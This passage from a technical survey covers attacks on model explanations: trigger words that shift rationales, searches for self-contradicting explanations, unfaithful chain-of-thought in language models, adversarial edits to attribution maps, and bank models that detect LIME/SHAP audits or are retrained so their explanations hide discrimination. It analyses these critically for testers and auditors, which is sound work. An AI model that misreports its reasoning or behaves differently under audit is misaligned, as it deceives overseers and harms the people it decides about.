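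Triggers found on one model also worked on others, with a slightly smaller effect and a lower capture rate. An adversary without the bank's weights might therefore train a substitute model and look for triggers on it. But the models tested all used BERT and were trained on the same tasks, and a loan applicant is unlikely to have the bank's training data.

On Movie and MultiRC, the triggers did more damage near the end of the text. The researchers consider this consistent with *Can Rationalization Improve Robustness?*, but that paper reports that the capture rate on MultiRC was highest at the start.

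### How well the attack kept the decision

A comparison on beer reviews, with SPECTRA as the model, sets UAT2E beside the hand-written sentences that Chen and colleagues used to change decisions.

| Attack | Accuracy (%) | Gold rationale F1 | Attack capture rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| UAT2E | 91.67 → 91.13 | 38.56 → 26.94 | 51.13 |
| Hand-written sentences | 91.07 → 76.92 | 38.30 → 37.04 | 14.91 |

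The hand-written sentences lowered the model's accuracy by 14 points but barely changed its agreement with human rationales. (The paper lists that change as 3.95, but the two scores differ by 1.26.) UAT2E barely changed accuracy but substantially changed agreement with human rationales. Neither attack could have replaced the other, which is the best argument for running both.

After the attack, SPECTRA still selected about 58% of the words it had selected before, and 83% of those that people had also marked as reasons. A reader would still see most of the real evidence, but with many irrelevant words around it.

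Zhang and colleagues treat predictions as generally consistent if accuracy changes by no more than 5 points. Their printed formula counts every text on which the model goes from right to wrong or from wrong to right. All five tasks have two possible answers, so the formula counts every changed decision, and the threshold allows up to one in twenty to change, or ten of the 200 film reviews in the test set. Subtracting one accuracy from the other would be an even weaker test, because changes in opposite directions would cancel out. The 0.54 points reported for UAT2E on SPECTRA exactly matches the difference between the two accuracies.

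The rationale measures use only the texts on which the decision did not change. This is reasonable, because a changed decision usually brings a larger change of rationale, which would inflate the result. But a bank can't tell from an average over those texts how often the attack achieves both of its aims. To find out, a tester should measure the share of all texts on which the decision stays the same and the rationale loses evidence that people marked.

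Two of the printed formulas also don't match their names. The one for gold rationale F1 divides the number of words that both masks select by the number that either selects, which is intersection over union. If people had marked "missed two credit card payments" in the ten-word example, two of those five words would be among the six the model selects after the attack, and the two masks together would cover nine words. Intersection over union would be 2/9 ≈ 0.22, while F1 would be 2 × 2/(5 + 6) ≈ 0.36. Whether these scores can be compared with the F1 scores of Chen and colleagues therefore depends on which calculation the published code performs.

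The formula for "rationale shift F1", which compares the model's selections before and after the attack, actually computes recall. It gives the share of the original selection that the model keeps, here 2/5, and ignores how much text the model adds. A rationalizer that highlighted the entire text would get a perfect score. BERT models selected more text under attack, so the score can make their rationales look more stable than they are.

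The attack is not a very realistic threat. It needs the model's weights, and it inserts 25 conspicuous words. One beer review opens with "miniseries ruins ich smashwords", and some of the triggers were email addresses from the vocabulary. The models read at most 256 tokens, so the triggers make up about a tenth of even the longest text. A refused applicant also gains nothing by making the refusal look silly. The attack is more useful to the bank's own engineers, who have the weights and can test whether their predictor will base decisions on commas. They should also insert 25 random words as a control, to separate the effect of the search from the effect of adding any irrelevant text.

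### Written explanations that contradict each other

A model that writes its rationale, instead of extracting words from the input, can state a fact in one explanation and deny it in the next. *Make Up Your Mind!* (Camburu, Shillingford et al., 2019) searched for such contradictions automatically.

Their model was given a premise and a second sentence, the hypothesis, and had to decide whether the hypothesis follows from the premise (entailment), conflicts with it (contradiction) or does neither (neutral). It wrote an explanation first, and a separate network then chose the label from the explanation alone.

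The method keeps the premise and looks for a new hypothesis that makes the model contradict its earlier explanation:

1. Train a second model, the reverse explainer, to reconstruct the hypothesis from the premise and the explanation.
2. Take an explanation that the original model wrote and generate statements that contradict it, by deleting "not" or by moving its terms into a template for another label. "X is Y" becomes "X is not Y", for example.
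3. Give each contradictory statement to the reverse explainer, which proposes a hypothesis that might produce it.
4. Run the original model on the new hypothesis and check whether its explanation exactly matches one of the contradictory statements.

One premise described a man in a red jacket snowboarding in midair. For the hypothesis "A guy is outside in the snow", the model predicted "entailment", with the explanation "Snowboarding is done outside." For "The guy is outside", a hypothesis found by the search, it predicted "contradiction", with the explanation "Snowboarding is not done outside."

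The search started from 9,824 test examples and found 1,044 contradictory pairs, of which 540 were distinct. The researchers read 100 of these and judged 82% of the new hypotheses realistic. At that rate, about 443 of the distinct pairs are realistic, equal to 4.51% of the number of test examples. Because the search requires an exact match, it misses contradictions in any other wording. The search needs no access to the model's weights, so an outside auditor with enough examples could use it.

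Reading explanations by hand was much less effective. The researchers read the first 50 test examples, plus 20 explanations that mentioned a woman and all 16 that mentioned snowboarding, and found no contradictions. A bank that reads a few dozen explanations before launch could easily miss the problem too.

Unlike UAT2E, this search isn't designed to keep the decision fixed. The label usually changes along with the explanation because the model derives one from the other.

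Camburu and colleagues conclude that a contradiction between explanations means either that at least one of them misreports how the model decided, or that the model decided badly at least once. They imagine a model that answers two questions about the same photograph. One answer is that there is an animal "because there is a dog in the image", and the other is that there is no Husky "because there is no dog in the image". If the model recognised the dog only when it processed the first question, both explanations are faithful and the error is in its image recognition. In the snowboarding case, a faulty decision is more likely, since the model derived the label from the false statement about snowboarding. A refused loan applicant could use a contradiction to demand a review without knowing which fault caused it.

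Jang, Majumder and colleagues (2023), in *KNOW How to Make Up Your Mind!*, made the search faster and more successful. They also inserted "not" and used a public database of everyday facts to replace adjectives and adverbs with their opposites and the last noun with an unrelated one. On WT5-base, a small model that labels sentence pairs and explains its labels, they found contradictions for 12.88% of test examples in 40 minutes. The older method took ten days and found them for 2.19%. The first published figure for a model therefore depends as much on the search method as on the model.

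Models with more convincing explanations did not always contradict themselves less. On a set of commonsense questions, people rated WT5-base's explanations above those of another model, CAGE (0.55 against 0.43 on a scale from 0 to 1), yet the attack succeeded more often on WT5-base (0.95% against 0.42%). On the sentence pairs, the better-rated model was also more consistent. Adding relevant facts from the database to the input removed 58% of the contradictions the attack had found, but new ones appeared, and the attack's success rate on WT5-base for sentence pairs fell only from 12.88% to 11.45%.

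### Contradictions in current language models

Larger language models contradict themselves less often than smaller ones, but they still do it. In *Existing LLMs Are Not Self-Consistent For Simple Tasks*, Lin, Tao and colleagues (2025) found contradictions when models compared points on a line or reasoned about a family tree. The smaller models were highly inconsistent, and even the reasoning models DeepSeek-R1 and o4-mini were not fully consistent.

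Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, looked for answers that stay the same when they should change. They asked 15 models 4,834 pairs of reversed questions, such as whether place A is south of place B and whether B is south of A. A model that answers "no" to both contradicts itself. Gemini 2.5 Flash correctly answered that the Ajay River in India is not south of Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina, because India is in the northern hemisphere. When asked the reverse, it often said no again, this time arguing that "south of" means little for places on different continents.

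The researchers collected ten answers to each question and flagged a pair only if accuracy on the two versions differed by at least 50 percentage points, the model leaned towards "yes" or "no" on similar questions, and the errors followed that lean. They flagged 13.49% of pairs for GPT-4o-mini, 0.37% for DeepSeek R1, and 0.04%, or two pairs, for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended thinking. All of these models are now more than a year old.

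The flagged pairs may not all be after-the-fact justifications, because reversing a question might lead the model to recall different facts. The median model changed the facts but kept the same type of argument in 52% of flagged pairs, and faulty recall could account for some of those. In another 18%, it used the same facts but changed the argument, which recall cannot explain. Before a model began to reason, its internal activity also partly revealed whether it leaned towards "yes" or "no".

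The lowest rates are hard to interpret. Arcuschin and colleagues estimate that about 2% of their question pairs are still ambiguous, which is more than the share they flagged for the best models. Claude's rate was also low partly because it sometimes declined to answer. With a limit of 1,024 reasoning tokens, it failed to commit to an answer at least once on 27.1% of questions. With 64,000 tokens, that fell to 6.5%, and the researchers flagged slightly more pairs.

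A single contradiction may also be due to chance. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) points out that a language model can give different answers and explanations when it receives the same input twice. A tester should first run the unchanged input several times, and then count only contradictions that occur more often with the changed input.

Passing such a test doesn't establish faithfulness. *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations* (2023) argues that these tests use only a model's outputs, so they measure whether those outputs agree with each other. If a bank's model always rejected applicants because of their postcode but always gave missed payments as the reason, its outputs would be consistent even though its explanations were false.

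Another approach is to ask the model what would have changed its decision, then make that change and see whether the decision changes. *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* (2025) found that models tend to suggest changes so large that they are bound to work. An income of 50,000 euros a month would probably have got the loan applicant approved, but knowing that doesn't help him. Smaller suggested changes often failed to change the decision. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* compared ten Llama-3 and Qwen-2.5 models and found that the larger ones were much more likely to suggest changes that worked.

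*Would this change your answer?* (2026) tested whether a model's explanations help an observer predict what the model will do when the input changes. Five other language models acted as observers. Without special training, two Qwen models gave explanations that did not improve the observers' predictions. Training the Qwen models to explain themselves improved the weaker observers' predictions but worsened the stronger ones', because the new explanations contained specific, confident claims that were often wrong.

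## Shifting feature attributions with small changes to the input

An adversary can also make small changes to the input that alter a feature attribution but not the decision. Most of this research uses images, where the changes can be too small to see. The adversary changes only the input, unlike a dishonest owner who alters the model to mislead LIME and SHAP, two popular attribution methods.

### How a gradient becomes an explanation

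The simplest attribution method computes the gradient of the model's output with respect to each input feature:

h(x) = ∂g/∂x

Here g is the score the model gives its chosen class, and h is the attribution. A large entry in h means that a tiny change in the corresponding feature would change the score quickly. For a photograph, the sizes of the entries form a heat map.

Integrated gradients, a common variant, averages the gradient along a straight path from a neutral baseline, such as a black image, to the input. It then multiplies each feature's average gradient by the difference between that feature's values in the input and the baseline. The resulting scores add up to the difference between the model's outputs for the input and the baseline.

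Take a model with only two features:

f = x₁ + 0.02 sin(100 x₂)

The function's gradient is (1, 2 cos(100 x₂)). When x₂ = 0, the gradient is (1, 2), so x₂ looks twice as important as x₁. When x₂ = 0.0157, the gradient is almost exactly (1, 0), so x₂ appears not to matter. This change in x₂ raises the output by only 0.02. An adversary can keep the output the same by also lowering x₁ by 0.02, and the top-ranked feature still changes from x₂ to x₁.

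Integrated gradients does better here because it ranks x₁ first both before and after the change. With x₁ = 1 and a baseline of zero, its attributions are (1, 0) before and (1, 0.02) after.

### Two attacks that keep the decision

Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017), in *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, looked for the change δ that solves

maximise D(I(x), I(x + δ)) subject to ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε and the same predicted class

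I is the attribution, scaled so that its scores add up to 1, and D measures how much two attributions differ. Under the first condition, no pixel may change by more than ε. One version of the attack lowers the scores of the k most important pixels, and another moves the attribution map's centre of mass as far as possible. A third draws importance towards a region the adversary chooses. In one example, the model still recognised a trailer truck, but the map now highlighted the cloud above it.

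They tested the first two versions on 512 photographs from the standard ImageNet collection that SqueezeNet, a small neural network, had classified correctly. The attribution methods were the plain gradient, integrated gradients and DeepLIFT, which compares each neuron's activity with its activity on a reference image. As a control, the researchers randomly raised or lowered every pixel's value by ε. With ε = 8, fewer than 30% of the 1,000 most important pixels remained in the top 1,000, on average, for all three methods. The deliberate attacks changed the attributions far more, and integrated gradients was the hardest method to shift.

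A tester who reports an overlap of 25% after an attack also needs to report the effect of random noise on the same maps. A low overlap can also exaggerate the visible change, because random noise left the overall shape of the maps largely intact. The distance the centre of mass moved agreed best with how different the maps looked.

Ghorbani and colleagues also attacked explanations that consist of training examples. Influence functions estimate which training images most affected a decision. Across 200 photographs of roses and sunflowers, a small change to each photograph left an average of only two of the five most influential training images in the top five. For one photograph, the model became more confident that it showed a sunflower, but the most influential training images changed from sunflowers to pink and red roses.

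Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019), in *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*, went further and made the explanation match any map they chose. Their search minimises

‖h(x_adv) − hᵗ‖² + γ ‖g(x_adv) − g(x)‖²

The first term pulls the heat map towards the target hᵗ. The second, weighted by γ, keeps the model's whole output close to the original. This method gave a photograph of a dog the explanation of a photograph of a cat. For another image, it made the heat map spell out a sentence saying that the explanation had been manipulated.

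Researchers altered 100 ImageNet photographs to attack each of six attribution methods, including integrated gradients, on a network called VGG-16. The network's predicted class stayed the same for every photograph, and its output changed by a median of around 0.001. The attack also worked on three other networks and on a second dataset, CIFAR-10. Integrated gradients may be harder to attack than the other methods, but it was still vulnerable.

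Many networks use the ReLU function, which returns z when z is positive and 0 otherwise. Its slope is constant on either side of zero, so its second derivative is zero there and can't guide the search. Both teams replaced ReLU with a smooth approximation called softplus during the search, then tested the altered images on the original network. Without this step, the search may fail even when the maps are fragile.

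### Why the maps move

A small change δ to the input changes the gradient by approximately Hδ, where the Hessian H measures how fast each slope changes. A linear model has the same slopes everywhere, so changing the input does not change its gradient. In the two-feature example, the slope for x₂ falls by 2 over a distance of 0.0157, or about 127 per unit.

Ghorbani and colleagues also attribute this fragility to the number of pixels, because many tiny changes add up. Suppose a model computes a weighted sum of d pixels with equal weights of 1/√d. Raising every pixel by ε raises the sum by ε√d, which is 10ε for 100 pixels and 100ε for 10,000. CIFAR-10's small images were harder to attack than ImageNet's larger ones. The decision can stay the same while the attribution map changes because, in a complex network, the direction of input change that alters the map most can be perpendicular to the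 one that alters the score most.

Dombrowski and colleagues explain the effect geometrically. All inputs with the same output form a surface, like a contour line on a map, and the gradient is perpendicular to it. If the gradient turns sharply as the input moves along the surface, the surface must be sharply curved. For gradients scaled to length 1, they prove that

‖h(p) − h(p₀)‖ ≤ |λmax| · d(p, p₀) ≤ βC · d(p, p₀)

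Here p and p₀ are two inputs with the same output, d is the distance between them along the surface, and λmax is the largest curvature nearby. The second inequality applies to networks that use softplus:

softplus(z) = (1/β) log(1 + e^(βz))

C depends on the network's weights, and β sets how closely softplus follows ReLU, which has a kink at zero.

In the two-feature example, the largest curvature is 200. The two points, with x₁ lowered to keep the output the same, lie about 0.026 apart along the contour. The bound therefore allows the gradient to change by up to about 5.3, but it actually changes by 1.05. Two vectors of length 1 can't differ by more than 2, so a limit of 5.3 excludes no possible change. The bound is useful only for a much flatter surface.

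### Smoothing the explanation

A smaller β gives a smaller bound, so Dombrowski and colleagues propose computing the explanation on a copy of the network that uses softplus with a β of about 1. The original network still makes the decisions. As z goes from −0.05 to 0.05, the slope of softplus rises from 0.007 to 0.993 if β is 100, but only from 0.49 to 0.51 if β is 1. Lowering β restored the original maps of attacked images for all six methods, although the proof covers only the gradient.

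SmoothGrad, an older method, averages the explanations for many noisy copies of the input and has a similar effect. If the noise in x₂ has a standard deviation of 0.03, the average gradient in the two-feature example is about (1, 0.02) at the first point and (1, 0) at the second, so x₁ ranks first at both. The curvature of the smoothed contour is at most about 2.2, which limits the change in the gradient to about 0.035, far too little to reverse the ranking.

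Dombrowski and colleagues also tested an attacker who knows about the smoothing and attacks the smoothed explanation directly. Both kinds of smoothing made the maps substantially harder, but not impossible, to manipulate. The softplus version needs one forward and one backward pass through the network, while SmoothGrad needs one of each for every noisy copy, and typically uses 10 to 50 copies.

Smoothing also makes the map less faithful, because the smoothed map describes a different network from the one that makes the decisions. At x₂ = 0, a tiny increase in x₂ raises the output twice as much as the same increase in x₁, but the smoothed map does not show this.

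### The gradient was right both times

In the two-feature example, (1, 2) and (1, 0) are both correct gradients. Ghorbani and colleagues likewise say of their own attack that the attribution method accurately measures the network's sensitivity at each input, and that the maps differ because the network is fragile. On this view, the attack exposes an irregular model rather than a false explanation.

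This is a good defence of the method, but it is little help to someone reading the map. The gradient is correct about tiny changes but misleading about larger ones. Someone who reads that x₂ matters most will probably expect a large change in x₂ to have a large effect. However, the sine term can never add or subtract more than 0.02, whereas raising x₁ from 0 to 1 adds 1.

A correct gradient can also depend on inputs that never occur. *Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent* (2020) proves that a function defined only on the surface where the real data lie can be extended to all other inputs with any slopes perpendicular to that surface. Suppose x₂ is 0 for every real applicant. Then the model f gives each applicant the same output as the simpler model x₁, but their gradients are (1, 2) and (1, 0).

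Attributions still have some uses despite these problems. The gradient measures how tiny changes to the input would affect the output, so an engineer who wants to know that can rely on it. If the maps change sharply under slight noise, the engineer learns that the model is irregular. An attribution can also suggest which feature to test. The engineer changes that feature by a realistic amount, runs the model again and checks whether the output changes.

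Acting on a single attribution map is much riskier when someone else supplied the input. A doctor might use a map to decide where to take a biopsy, or a bank might use one to tell an applicant what to improve. They should at least recompute the map for several slightly altered inputs, and they still need to rerun the model to see the effect of a larger change.

### A wrong decision with a normal-looking map

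The attacks so far keep the decision and change the map. ADV², an attack by Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2018), in *Interpretable Deep Learning under Fire*, does the reverse. (This is a different team from the one that built UAT2E.) It addresses the hope that heat maps will expose tampering, since an ordinary attack on the decision often leaves the map looking odd. ADV² minimises

ℓ_prd(f(x), c_t) + λ ℓ_int(g(x; f), m_t)

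while keeping every pixel within ε of the original. In this formula f is the classifier and g the explanation method. The first term pushes the decision towards a class c_t that the adversary has chosen. The second keeps the map close to a target m_t, usually the map of the untouched image.

The researchers attacked 1,000 ImageNet photographs on each of two networks, with four explanation methods:

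- GRAD uses the plain gradient.
- CAM combines the activity in the network's last convolutional layer, where it has already detected shapes and parts of objects.
- RTS trains a second network to predict the map.
- MASK searches for a small region whose removal lowers the score.

ADV² changed the decision to the chosen class in 96% to 100% of cases, almost as often as an ordinary attack, while keeping the attribution maps close to the originals. The average overlap with the original map (intersection over union) was 0.65 for MASK and 0.93 for RTS, compared with 0.21 and 0.29 after an ordinary attack. ADV² also worked on a competition-winning model that sorts photographs of skin lesions into seven diseases, where the average overlap exceeded 0.62 for every method. The researchers count an overlap above 0.5 as plausible, but this threshold is borrowed from object detection and does not measure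 how often a dermatologist would accept the map.

ADV² also made the network assign a photograph to one class while giving it the attribution map of a photograph from another class. The decision changed as intended every time. A map that looks right is therefore weak evidence that nobody has tampered with the decision.

*Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Adversarial Environments* (Noppel, 2026) describes composite attacks, which use poisoned training data to control the model's decision and small changes to each input to control the explanation.

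### Recent attacks

ADV² and the two earlier attacks need the model's weights. eXIAA, by Pesce, Wei and Mengaldo (2025), in *EXIAA*, needs only the model's predictions and explanations. For a photograph of a dog, it works as follows:

1. Find the class that the model considers second most likely, say "cat".
2. Take the cat photograph that the model classifies most confidently, and compute its explanation.
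3. Select the features (single colour values of single pixels) that count most strongly in favour of "cat".
4. Blend those values into the same places in the dog photograph, with a small weight α.

If α is 0.06, a value of 100 in the dog photograph and 200 in the cat photograph combine to give 106. The attack combines the photographs once, without a long search. The table gives results for α = 0.06 and DeepLIFT SHAP, which averages DeepLIFT over several reference images. The change between the two maps is the sum of all their differences as a percentage of the original map's total, so it can exceed 100%.

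| Network | Share of positive features copied | Change after eXIAA | Change after random noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 1% | 17.8% | 21.8% |
| ResNet-18 | 10% | 52.8% | 49.9% |
| ResNet-18 | 40% | 79.5% | 66.0% |
| ViT-B16 | 1% | 45.4% | 21.6% |
| ViT-B16 | 10% | 109.3% | 56.3% |
| ViT-B16 | 40% | 144.3% | 82.1% |

On ViT-B16, a transformer, the attack shifted the attributions about twice as much as noise did when it copied 1% or 10% of the features. On ResNet-18, an older convolutional network, noise shifted them slightly more than the attack at 1% and nearly as much at 10%. Pesce and colleagues' claim that their method significantly outperforms noise holds for ResNet-18 only when the attack copies many features. With 10% copied, each network's confidence in its original class moved by about 2.4 percentage points, compared with less than 1 point with noise. As with UAT2E, a tester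 should also count how many decisions changed.

Babadi and Karimipour (2026), in *Right Predictions, Misleading Explanations*, attacked CLIP, a model that scores how well an image matches a piece of text. Its heat map shows how similar each patch of the image is to the text. Their attack, X-Shift, makes selected patches more similar to an unrelated word, such as "ground", while keeping the label "bench" for the whole image. They report the intersection over union of the most similar patches before and after the attack, converted here to the share of those patches that stayed among the most similar. On ImageNet, 62% to 71% stayed, depending on the version of CLIP. The share was 71% to 76% on MS-COCO and 84% to 93% on Flickr30k. No class probability moved by more than 0.004 on average. The paper describes the effect as consistent across datasets, but the Flickr30k maps barely changed.

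The attack follows gradients through the model, so in practice an adversary needs a copy of the weights, which are public for CLIP. Babadi and Karimipour nevertheless call it grey-box and say that it needs no access to the model's parameters. Their test of which parts of the attack matter is also hard to accept. The terms protecting the decision gave the lowest overlap when used alone (0.72, against 0.79 for the full attack), which means they shifted the map the most, yet Babadi and Karimipour conclude that these terms cannot shift it by themselves. Until somebody resolves this, a tester should include random noise of the same size as a control.

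In audio, the changes an attack makes have to be inaudible. *The Perceived Fragility of Explanations in Audio Models* (Kitłowski, Wiącek and Modrzejewski, 2026) tests an attack on three models that detect AI-generated music, using 100 recordings. The attack searches for noise that changes the attribution map, with penalties for noise loud enough to be heard over the music and for changing the model's decision. The altered recordings had median scores of 3.77 to 4.43, depending on the model, on PESQ, a software measure of sound quality that runs from −0.5 to 4.5. An attack that ignored audibility scored about 2.8. No people listened to the recordings for these scores.

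Kitłowski and colleagues summarise each attack in one number:

score = (1 − (C + T)/2) × Q, or 0 if the decision changed

C is the cosine similarity between the old and new maps, T is the overlap of their most important parts, and Q is sound quality from 0 to 1. With C = 0.4, T = 0.2 and Q = 0.9, the score is 0.63. In a ranking of the models by these scores, AST was the easiest to attack and SpecTTTra the hardest, but the ranks do not show how far the maps moved. Dense rock and electronic music was easier to attack than quiet classical recordings, probably because it hides more noise.

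### Defences against an attacker who knows about them

An experiment with ADV² shows why a defence needs testing against an attacker who knows about it. Feature squeezing detects altered images by blurring an image slightly, or reducing its colours, and checking whether the model's decision changes. Blurring caught about 99% of the ADV² images. Zhang, Wang and colleagues then adapted the attack so that blurring would not change the decision. Detection fell to 16.5% for images built to fool MASK and 3.4% for those built to fool RTS, and the attribution maps looked about as normal as before.

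One defence is to run several explanation methods and compare their maps, because an image built to fool one method often fails to fool another. Images built to fool MASK produced a MASK map only 0.09 away from the original map, on a scale from 0 to 1, but an RTS map 0.74 away. Methods also disagree on unaltered images, so someone has to decide how much disagreement is suspicious. Zhang, Wang and colleagues proposed this defence but left building it for later. They warn that an attacker who knows which methods are in use could search for an image that fools all of them. Anyone using the defence would also have to pay for every extra method they run.

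They built a defence for RTS, an explanation method that learns to draw its maps. They retrained it on ADV² images so that its map would change when an image had been attacked. After that, ADV² could no longer produce normal-looking maps, and the maps of untouched images stayed nearly the same. But the training used only ADV², so a different attack might still succeed. The defence also works only for explanation methods that learn, and it requires running the attack throughout training.

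A mathematical guarantee would avoid the guessing because it holds against every attacker who stays within its conditions, even one who knows how it works. The curvature bound is one such guarantee for explanations. To certify a particular photograph with it, one would need a value for C and a limit on the distance between two images along the surface, which can be much longer than the straight line between them. The bound also applies only to inputs with the same output.

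Zhang, Wang and colleagues prove a constraint on attacks that do change the decision. If integrated gradients uses the original image as its baseline, the absolute values of the scores must add up to at least the change in the model's output. An attack that raises a probability from 0.1 to 0.9 must therefore produce a total of at least 0.8. Spread over the 50,176 pixels of a typical ImageNet input, that is about 0.00002 per pixel, too little to see on a heat map. A reviewer also would not normally have the original image to use as the baseline.

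Adversarial training has the most encouraging recent results. *On the Effectiveness of Explanation-Aware Adversarial Training* (Hahnemann, Noppel and colleagues, 2026) compared three ordinary versions of this training with three that also penalise changes in the explanation. It also included three earlier defences designed for explanations. All the tests used GradCAM, which weights the network's last convolutional layer by gradients.

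Ordinary adversarial training was very effective and outperformed the dedicated defences, although it does not use explanations. It was also faster, taking 91 to 96 seconds in one comparison, while the versions that also use the explanation took 589 to 607 seconds. The protection carried over to attacks with other goals and other target maps, so a defender does not have to guess the adversary's exact goal.

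The defences reduced accuracy on untouched images by 5 to 22 percentage points. If a bank's model lost that much accuracy, it would make 50 to 220 more wrong decisions per thousand applications. Hahnemann and colleagues also note that stronger or new attacks often still fool models trained this way. A tester should therefore attack the finished model with more search steps than the training used. A bank also should not assume that the result holds for text, where UAT2E still worked on a model trained on altered inputs.

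## Checking explanations supplied by a model owner who may be dishonest

A bank that refuses people loans because of their race has a motive to supply explanations that mention only income and missed payments. It can build a model that behaves differently when it is being tested, retrain the model until its attributions look harmless, or explain a different model from the one that makes the decisions.

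### How LIME and SHAP query a model

LIME and SHAP send a model altered inputs and study its outputs, so they work on any model and do not need its weights. To explain one refusal, LIME makes up many variants z of the application x, with other incomes, job histories and so on. It then fits a simple model g, usually a weighted sum of the features, by minimising

Σ π(z) · (f(z) − g(z))² + Ω(g), where π(z) = exp(−d(x, z)²/σ²)

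Here f is the bank's model and d is the distance between the variant and the real application. The weight π makes closer variants count more, σ sets how quickly π falls with distance, and Ω penalises a complicated g. The weights in the fitted g are the explanation.

SHAP compares the model's average output with and without a feature's value supplied. Suppose the probability of approval is 0.5 with neither race nor income supplied, 0.6 with only income, 0.2 with only race, and 0.2 with both. Adding race lowers the probability by 0.3 if race comes first and by 0.4 if it comes after income. SHAP averages over the possible orders, so race scores −0.35. Income scores +0.05, and the two scores add up to the total change of −0.30.

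When SHAP leaves out a feature such as income, the model still needs a value for it, so common versions of SHAP use values from other applicants. This can create impossible applicants, such as a nineteen-year-old with thirty years in the same job. LIME also creates them, because it changes features without checking that they still fit together.

### A model that recognises the audit

In *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2020) showed how a model owner can exploit the odd applicants that these methods generate. The attack uses a discriminatory model, an innocuous model and a detector. The owner runs LIME or SHAP on some real records, labels the generated inputs as queries and the originals as real, and trains the detector to tell them apart. When an input arrives, the detector sends it to the discriminatory model if it looks real and to the innocuous model if it looks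 like a query. Real applicants still face discrimination, while the explanation mostly describes the innocuous model.

The researchers tried this on COMPAS (records of people arrested in Florida, used to predict reoffending), Communities and Crime (crime rates in American communities) and German Credit (loan applicants). They varied how well the detector worked and counted how often the sensitive feature, such as race, appeared among the three most important features. The attack made both methods give innocuous explanations for extremely biased models. *SHLIME* (2025), which proposes a defence, uses their COMPAS results as its reference.

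A rough calculation shows how good the detector has to be. Suppose it recognises 95% of LIME's queries, whatever their features. In the discriminatory model, race has an effect of 0.8. In the innocuous model, race has no effect and an irrelevant feature, say the day of the week on which the person applied, has an effect of 0.5. LIME fits its weighted sum to a mixture of the two models' answers:

- race: 0.05 × 0.8 + 0.95 × 0 = 0.04
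- day of the week: 0.05 × 0 + 0.95 × 0.5 = 0.475

The irrelevant feature looks about twelve times as important as race. Race would rank first only if the detector were much worse, recognising fewer than about 62% of the queries.

The assumption that the detector misses queries at random favours the bank, because the detector will more often miss variants that closely resemble the real application, and LIME gives those extra weight. If each missed query counted four times as much as a recognised one, race would appear as about 0.14 and the day of the week as about 0.41. The attack would still hide the discrimination from anyone who looks only at the top-ranked feature, but an auditor who checks whether race has any effect might notice it.

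The detector also mistakes some real applicants for queries. If it does this to 2% of applicants, those applicants get the innocuous model's decision, so the bank discriminates slightly less than it intended.

### Retraining the model until its attributions look harmless

Gradient-based attributions do not use made-up applicants, so a detector of this kind is no use against them. The owner can change the model's weights instead. Heo, Joo and Moon (2019), in *Fooling Neural Network Interpretations via Adversarial Model Manipulation*, retrained finished networks to minimise

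L = L_C + λ L_F

L_C is the ordinary classification error, and L_F measures how far the attributions are from what the owner wants. If the owner wants every heat map to highlight the edge of the picture, for example, L_F is the mean squared difference between the map and a mask that marks only the edge. The owner does not change the inputs, and the manipulation also works on images that were not used in the retraining.

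The researchers manipulated three image networks in this way to distort the maps produced by Grad-CAM and by layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which passes a score back from the output through each layer. They moved the map to the edge, lowered the scores of the most important pixels, or shifted the map's centre of mass. By their own thresholds, the manipulation succeeded on more than half of 10,000 test images in 17 of the 18 combinations of network, goal and method. The accuracy of the networks' first guesses on ImageNet fell by 0.2 to 3.1 percentage points. The researchers also tried a harder goal, swapping the explanations of two objects so that the map for "elephant" highlighted a fire engine. This usually worked when they used LRP on VGG19, but almost never worked on DenseNet121.

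They also trained a network to predict people's incomes, then retrained it so that LRP gave race and sex almost no importance. Its accuracy was essentially unchanged. They describe a developer who finds that his model is biased and retrains it to change the explanation, because that is easier than removing the bias.

Heo and colleagues then checked whether the manipulated network had really changed its reasoning, which would have made the new map accurate. On DenseNet121, they altered pixels in the order of importance given by each map and measured how fast the output fell. The original map still identified the pixels that mattered to the manipulated network. The new map did worse than a random order, so it was false. A regulator could run the same kind of check on a submitted model by testing whether changing the supposedly important features affects the output more than changing random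 ones. This requires neither the original model nor its training data, although Heo and colleagues believe that a regulator would need one or the other to detect the bias.

Adding noise to the weights is a less demanding check, but it did not expose the manipulation. An adversarially trained network could also be manipulated, so training that protects explanations against an outsider who alters the input may not protect them against the owner. SmoothGrad was harder to manipulate, and the network lost about 10% of top-5 accuracy (how often the right class is among its five best guesses) before the SmoothGrad maps looked convincingly wrong.

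An honest owner might cause the same problem by accident. Some developers penalise a model during training when its explanation differs from one people approve of, hoping it will stop relying on irrelevant background. Noppel and Wressnegger point out in *SoK* that this training closely resembles the attack, and that the model may learn to produce the approved explanation without changing how it decides.

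### A credit model that hides gender behind taxes

The two-feature example in the discussion of heat maps had a gradient that depended on inputs no real applicant has. A model owner can create such a gradient deliberately. *Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent* describes a credit model that computes 0.9 × gender + 0.1 × income, where gender is 1 for men and −1 for women. Its gradient is (0.9, 0.1), which makes the discrimination obvious.

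The bank now adds the applicant's taxes as a third feature. Everyone pays 40% of their income, so 0.4 × income − taxes is zero for every real applicant. The bank can add 1,000 times this quantity to the model without changing any decisions. For a woman with an income of 1 (in scaled units), the original model gives −0.9 + 0.1 = −0.8, and the new one gives −0.9 + 400.1 − 400 = −0.8.

| Gradient | Gender | Income | Taxes |
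|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Manipulated model | 0.9 | 400.1 | −1,000 |
| Either model, realistic changes only | 0.9 | 0.086 | 0.034 |

The manipulated gradient makes the decision look almost entirely financial. It correctly describes what would happen if somebody's income rose while their taxes stayed the same, which never happens. The last row shows the gradient after a projection removes the part that points in impossible directions, and gender comes first again. Anders and colleagues, who devised the example, propose this projection as a defence.

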